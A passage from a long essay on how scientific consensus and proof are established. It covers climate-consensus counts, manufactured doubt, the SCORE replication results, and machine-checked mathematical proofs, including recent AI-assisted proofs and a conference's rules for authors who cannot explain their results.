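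Dellsén limits the argument to claims that experts might plausibly get wrong, so it gives no reason to worry that all astronomers think the Earth is round. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén adds that experts, unlike laypeople, should assess the evidence in their field for themselves. Laypeople are usually right to defer to experts, but when an expert defers to her colleagues, laypeople lose one of the independent judgments they were relying on.

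### The climate consensus

Researchers have probably tried to measure agreement among climate scientists more often than among any other group. In 2004 Oreskes read the abstracts of papers found by searching a database for "global climate change". She found that 75% accepted that humans are warming the planet, 25% took no position, and none rejected it. In 2013 John Cook and his colleagues rated a larger set of abstracts. About 33% accepted human-caused warming, 66% took no position, and 1% rejected it or expressed doubt. Among the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% accepted human-caused warming, which is the source of the well-known 97% figure.

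The economist Richard Tol and other critics asked why so many of Cook's abstracts took no position on whether humans are causing climate change. *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus* (Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues, 2017) explains that Cook's team re-rated 894 papers from Oreskes's sample and found that only 28% accepted the claim and none rejected it. Oreskes, unlike Cook's team, had assumed that papers about the effects of climate change, or about ways to limit it, accepted that humans cause it.

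An abstract that doesn't mention the cause of global warming is poor evidence of whether its author thinks humans are responsible. Someone writing about coral has no reason to explain why the sea is getting warmer, just as Ines Moreau has no reason to say that yeast evolved. But a researcher who mentions human-caused warming in passing may have accepted it from others, so the count shows how many papers assume the claim is true, which is different from how many researchers have tested it.

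The people counting were not neutral, since they belonged to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate scepticism. Cook, BaerbelW and colleagues (2026) recall that the site's supporters paid the journal's publication fee within nine hours. President Obama then tweeted the result and added the word "dangerous", though the study had not measured agreement about danger. Other counts and surveys, using different methods, have also found agreement of 97% or more, so the basic figure does not depend on one team.

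Scientists could still agree this widely for bad reasons, which the proposed conditions can help to rule out. The most useful evidence is that the stratosphere, high in the atmosphere, has cooled, as the theory of greenhouse warming predicts. It should have warmed if a brighter Sun had caused global warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews the research, is climate science's closest equivalent to Stegenga's rules.

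| Proposal | What it requires | Human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|
| Tucker | An uncoerced, varied and large group | Researchers in many countries with opposed interests, though some critics allege pressure to conform |
| Miller | Shared standards, several kinds of evidence, social diversity | Laboratory physics, temperature records and the cooling stratosphere agree; diversity is harder to judge |
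| Stegenga | Rules for including and weighing evidence | The IPCC reviews the published research and states its confidence in each finding |
| Solomon | One theory with all the successes | No rival explains both the warming surface and the cooling stratosphere |
| Vickers | 95% of a large, international and diverse community | 97% or more in several counts |

Agreement would be worth little if scientists were pressured into it. Steven Koonin and Scott Atlas allege such pressure in "The Consensus Trap", but they accept that greenhouse gases warm the planet. If two of the fiercest critics of the climate consensus accept its central claim, fear is unlikely to be the main reason that others do.

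The conditions support a narrow claim about what is causing global warming, and Pearce and colleagues think it is too narrow for counting the scientists who agree with it to be worthwhile. In 2013 the IPCC declined to give a best estimate of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, because different lines of evidence pointed to different values. It gave a best estimate of 3°C in 2021. Scientists also disagreed in 2013 about what was driving the increase in Atlantic hurricanes. Even complete agreement on such questions would not settle what governments should do, which depends on what people value. Pearce and colleagues are right about policy, but Dellsén has argued that disagreements like these make the agreement on the basic claim more credible. Climate scientists who argue openly about hurricanes are probably not just repeating one another when they agree about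 the cause of warming.

Pearce and colleagues also doubt that publicising the figure changes minds. Surveys in 2026 give this doubt some support. The National Center for Science Education's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) reports that 58% of Americans know that most scientists think global warming is happening, while 20% think there is a lot of disagreement. *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026), also from the National Center for Science Education, reports that 48% think human activity is the main cause, a share that has hardly changed in a decade. Nobody knows what these percentages would have been if either the campaign or the opposition to it had not existed.

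### Doubt for sale

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and the historian Erik Conway argue that politically motivated people outside climate science manufactured a controversy about it, as others had done for tobacco. Such a campaign can succeed just by keeping the argument going. If campaigners demand more scrutiny however strong the evidence becomes, an outsider who looks for signs of dispute will find them.

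Miller and Tucker suggest asking what best explains the dissent as well as the consensus. If money explains the dissent, an outsider can set the dissenters aside and judge the agreement among the rest. This seems right, within limits. A company will pay for objections whether or not its product is dangerous, so the existence of a paid objection is almost no evidence either way. The objection could still be correct, and specialists have to examine it. People on the majority side can also misuse the test. Vridar complains that scholars dismiss those who doubt that Jesus existed as a single group of hostile atheists, although the doubters include Buddhists and Christians.

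Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a more formal test in 2015. On their account, dissent from a claim is harmful if it meets four conditions together:

1. Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research breaks the field's established standards.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the cost of greater risks to the public.
4. The producers and the public are largely different people.

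A sloppy study denying that second-hand smoke causes cancer, paid for by a cigarette company, would meet all four conditions. Wegener's theory would not, because nobody would have come to harm if geologists had wrongly believed that continents move. Barry Marshall's claim about ulcers comes closer to meeting them, since a wrong theory could have hurt patients. But his claim threatened the sales of acid-reducing drugs, so he was not protecting producers at the public's expense.

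The condition about standards is the weak point of the test, because the majority sets the standards. Intemann and de Melo-Martín, who raised a similar objection to Longino's rules, also think it is a mistake to demand that scientists all agree before governments act. The demand misrepresents science and can silence honest critics. It also helps the merchants of doubt, because one hired dissenter can then delay a decision. Kirstin Borgerson similarly suggests requiring less certainty for action than for knowledge, so that companies gain less by paying for doubt. Miller replies that scientists in a field still have to know when they may stop answering their critics.

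John Beatty and Alfred Moore would ask the minority to agree that it got a fair hearing, and then to let the majority's position stand as the group's. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel think this is too much to ask of persistent minorities. A hired critic would also have good reason to refuse.

Silencing dissenters would also damage the evidence that outsiders rely on. If climate scientists suppressed the 3%, an outsider would see complete agreement and could not tell whether it came from the evidence or from fear. The agreement would no longer meet Tucker's condition that nobody forced it, and outsiders would lose the reassurance that Dellsén finds in open disagreement. Longino's rule lets a field stop replying to someone who ignores its answers, but it does not require anyone to stop that person from speaking.

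### Half of published findings

People who distrust scientific consensus often cite failed replications, and the largest set of these in the social sciences appeared in April 2026. It came from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55%. Some papers supplied several claims, and with each paper counted equally, about 49% of the papers replicated.

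The replications were usually large enough to have a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so bad luck cannot explain many of the failures. The median correlation was 0.10 in the replications, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Success rates ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 measures of success. Researchers could attempt only the studies they had the means to repeat, which may have made the sample less representative.

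Other parts of SCORE examined the original data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that for each of 100 papers, at least five analysts independently tested the same question with the same data. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of these analyses. Some published claims therefore depend on analytic choices that another competent researcher would have made differently.

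These results concern single published findings, because the researchers took claims from papers without asking whether anyone else had repeated the work or whether the field had accepted it. A finding in a new paper is at about the stage of Moreau's manuscript when it reached the journal, while a consensus is closer to the sentence in the textbook. In between come independent replications, like those that raised the odds in the yeast example, or several kinds of evidence, like those geologists had before they accepted sea-floor spreading.

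Researchers seem to know that a published claim is not necessarily accepted in its field. In SCORE, two groups forecast which claims would replicate, one through structured discussion and the other through a prediction market, and their best forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time. They already doubted many of the findings that failed to replicate, so a reader who took each published paper as the view of its field would have trusted those findings more than the field did.

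A consensus built only on published papers can still share their faults. In a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the results were statistically significant, probably because journals and authors prefer positive results. A review article that combines 50 such papers may seem to offer 50 independent confirmations, but the same filter selected them all. Like the pathologists looking at Palmer's slides, the papers could agree because of what the method hid.

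## Does a machine-checked proof still need an audience?

A mathematical proof is a chain of logical steps, and if each step follows from the ones before it, the theorem holds even if nobody reads the proof. Mathematicians also do not work from samples of data, so chance results and unpublished studies cannot mislead them as they mislead psychologists. Mathematics is therefore the hardest test of the view that researchers establish a claim by persuading informed sceptics.

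A mathematician can also share all her evidence, unlike the ornithologist with the rare bird. But a proof with a hidden mistake can feel as certain to its author as a sound one. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2012) wrote in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that an argument that has convinced only its author is not a proof, and that it is the author's job to convince everyone else.

### Proof as a message

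The best-known defence of this view is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979). It describes a mathematician who finds a proof and looks for someone to tell. He rethinks the proof if his friends are not convinced; otherwise he circulates a draft and then sends a paper to a journal. Readers who believe the theorem restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. After enough of this, mathematicians treat the theorem as true.

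Their evidence was that mathematicians often make mistakes and that other mathematicians find them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match, and nobody found the flaw for 11 years. In another case, mathematicians weighed proofs much as biologists weigh replications. American and Japanese topologists announced contradictory results about the same object and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find the other's mistake. A third group then produced a new proof that agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese group went away to reconsider.

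De Millo and colleagues attacked a plan to prove by formal logic that computer programs work correctly. They argued that nobody would read such proofs, so people could believe them only "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". They also thought that almost no theorem in mathematics would ever get a complete formal proof. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that an anthology editor's colleague accused their paper of polemical overreach.

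The prediction about theorems was wrong. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) counts nearly 300,000 theorems in one library of computer-checked mathematics. But De Millo and colleagues also made a logical point that still holds. People begin with an informal idea of what they want to prove, and no formal method can show that they have translated it correctly.

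### Proof as understanding

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer, which checked more cases than anyone could check by hand. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston (1994) thought that few of them doubted the theorem, but that they wanted to understand why it was true. He believed that mathematicians' real product is human understanding.

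Thurston had learned this partly from his early work on foliations, a topic in geometry. He quickly proved a series of major theorems and wrote them up in a conventional, forbidding style. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, although plenty of interesting questions remained. They knew his results but found the proofs too hard to learn from.

He later worked on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, and this time sent informal notes to about 1,200 people. At a 1980 workshop he found that he could explain some parts of his main proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. For other parts, the reverse was true. He concluded that mathematicians always address a proof to a particular audience.

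Thurston also thought mathematics is reliable because people think critically about ideas. He said they are not very good at checking a proof line by line, but quite good at noticing where an idea might fail. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had provoked his essay, answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that Thurston was an extraordinarily powerful mathematician and should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Someone with less insight may need a rigorous written proof to know whether an idea works.

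### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, called d here, is usually much larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so d is 330. Occasionally c is larger, as in 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and d is only 30. The conjecture is that c exceeds d by a clear margin only finitely often. More exactly, for any ε above 0, only finitely many such sums have c greater than d^(1+ε).

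In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted four long papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. They used his own theory, called inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which almost nobody else knew. Workshops in 2015 and 2016 did not win the theory general acceptance, according to *easy as abc* (2022), a post on Lipton's blog. Ziman asked, at the least, that other people be able to accept a publicly shareable claim or make a definite objection to it. For years few mathematicians could do either with Mochizuki's argument.

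In March 2018 two German number theorists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. Scholze and Stix concluded in *Why abc is still a conjecture* that "there is no proof". They located the gap at Corollary 3.12 and thought small changes could not repair it. Mochizuki (2018) replied in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)* that their objections were vague and that they had not rigorously proved any of them.

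Mochizuki was asking his critics to meet the standard they thought he had not met. Under O'Neil's rule he had the burden of proof, so they needed only to show that a step was missing. The rule would be unfair if nobody had tried to follow his argument, but Scholze and Stix had travelled to Japan to do so.

A journal of Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in 2021. He was its chief editor, but a special committee that excluded him accepted the papers. In *Latest on abc*, Peter Woit of Columbia University called the acceptance very odd, because experts had publicly identified a flaw and still stood by their objection. Most mathematicians continued to treat the conjecture as open. Woit later wrote in *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that only a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham still defended the proof.

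In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), the mathematician Kirti Joshi disagrees with both sides. He says Mochizuki's argument needs many different versions of a certain structure, and that Mochizuki never clearly proved they exist. Scholze and Stix noticed the problem, but Joshi thinks they were wrong to conclude that such versions cannot exist.

*'The world will never be the same'* (Raw Story, December 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had announced a proof of the abc conjecture. He and a colleague had worked heavily with Claude, the company's AI model. A new proof does not show that Mochizuki's is correct, because a faulty argument can have a true conclusion. As of November 2026, nobody had put Mochizuki's argument into a form that a computer could check.

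### Kepler's conjecture

A computer check did settle an earlier case in which referees were stuck. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of packing equal balls is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. The proof took about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computer calculations. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, recounts that after years of work the referees reported that they were "99% certain" but could not check all the calculations. The main paper appeared in 2005 with that caveat.

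Hales had already started a project to rewrite the whole proof so that a computer could check every step. He and his collaborators finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. The check confirmed the referees' judgment, which they could not have proved themselves.

Mathematicians who check proofs by machine now mostly use Lean, a program that Leo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from earlier steps or from a few axioms. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

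### Checking the right statement

Lean can show that a statement follows from the axioms, but people have to judge whether it is the statement they meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone could easily write this in Lean for all "natural numbers". But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement would be false.

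Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof will pass. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who assumed so because a paper came with Lean code would have been wrong for about one paper in eight.

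Lean itself can also have bugs, and programmers fixed a serious one in 2026. Mathematicians can guard against such bugs by running the same proof through checkers that different people wrote. This doesn't help if the statement is wrong, since every checker would accept the proof of the same wrong statement.

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a paper claiming to prove that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers, which is a well-known open problem. A referee declined to look for the mistake, because claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain one that is hard to find, and suggested trying Lean instead. Fukui spent months trying to formalize the proof with the help of AI and got stuck at one step, where the paper had wrongly assumed that an expression that is not a perfect square in general can never take a square value. For example, t² + 1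 is not the square of any polynomial, but when t is 0 it equals 1, which is a square.

Some invented figures show why the referee's advice was good. Suppose that one such paper in 1,000 is right, and that a referee who reads a wrong one misses the flaw 10% of the time. The referee's approval would raise the chance that the paper is right from 0.1% to only about 1%. If just one wrong proof in 100,000 got past both Lean and a careful reader of the statement, passing both checks would raise that chance to about 99%.

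Lean revealed Fukui's mistake only indirectly. It would not accept the proof until Fukui stated the missing claim as a separate assumption, and then anyone could see that the paper had not proved it. Formalising Mochizuki's argument might do the same for Corollary 3.12. If the formalisation succeeded, his critics could question only his definitions, though a failure would not prove that the gap is impossible to fill.

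### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains it with a dial wired to many on-off switches. The switches act in groups of limited size, and each group adds its own amount to the reading when all its switches are on. According to the conjecture, if the reading varies a good deal between settings, there must be at least one switch that changes it noticeably, on average, when flipped, however many switches there are.

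The switches stand for the bits of an input, and the dial for the probability that a quantum computer answers yes. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the next, and soon predict the quantum computer's answer for most inputs. A quantum computer therefore could not answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer would need.

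Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2019. They withdrew it because Paata Ivanishvili had found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, as Aaronson reported in an update to his blog post on their work, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. This way of catching a mistake fits De Millo and colleagues' account of proof.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Its AI system, using an unreleased Anthropic model, had found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean accepted it. PSI also gave the proof to four specialists who had settled a special case that August. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) organises the argument into four main steps and connects each to earlier research. It deliberately proves a weaker numerical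 result to make the ideas easier to see.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he did not yet understand the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had understood it. The certificate all but rules out a flaw like the one in 2019. The experts could confirm that the theorem was the one people cared about and explain its ideas to others.

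Later that month Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before anyone had written the argument out for readers. He published 17 million lines of Lean, written with Claude, and a four-page note in which he said he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers and confirmed that it proved the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis.

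People had checked the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis years before the proof. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean had assigned it one that nobody had chosen. If that value had been 0, an early version of the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Two mathematicians worked out that it was about −0.98. The proof therefore had an audience, but they checked the statement and reran the program without having to follow the argument.

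Mathematicians still want to follow a machine-checked proof, and within days of one appearing, some proposed a joint project to write a readable version. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines that a computer had produced an incomprehensible proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known the theorem was true but would still have had to discover the ideas that made its proof important.

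Anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate result from a machine-checked proof has to read what it states, even if the final theorem is right. In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of it with the papers it followed. The final statement was right, but some intermediate results covered only special cases of the published ones.

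### Authors who cannot explain their results

Conferences now receive proofs that their authors do not understand. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, publicly lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the conference introduced new rules because AI makes it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The organisers worry about talks by speakers who cannot answer basic questions.

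Authors may use AI, but they must put their names on their submissions, make them public and submit no more than five. They must also record a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas. Authors cannot use the video to supply a proof missing from the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

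A correct and important result could therefore fail because its author cannot explain it. Dang and Bright argued that scientists need not believe the conclusions they publish, and William Bragg could explain and defend a theory he doubted. By contrast, an author with a Lean certificate can be sure of a theorem she cannot explain. STOC's rule makes sense for a conference, where people go to learn from one another, but it would be a bad way to decide which theorems are true.

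The organisers call the rules experiments and will not announce their first decisions until February 2027. A video is also a weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and viewers cannot interrupt with questions.
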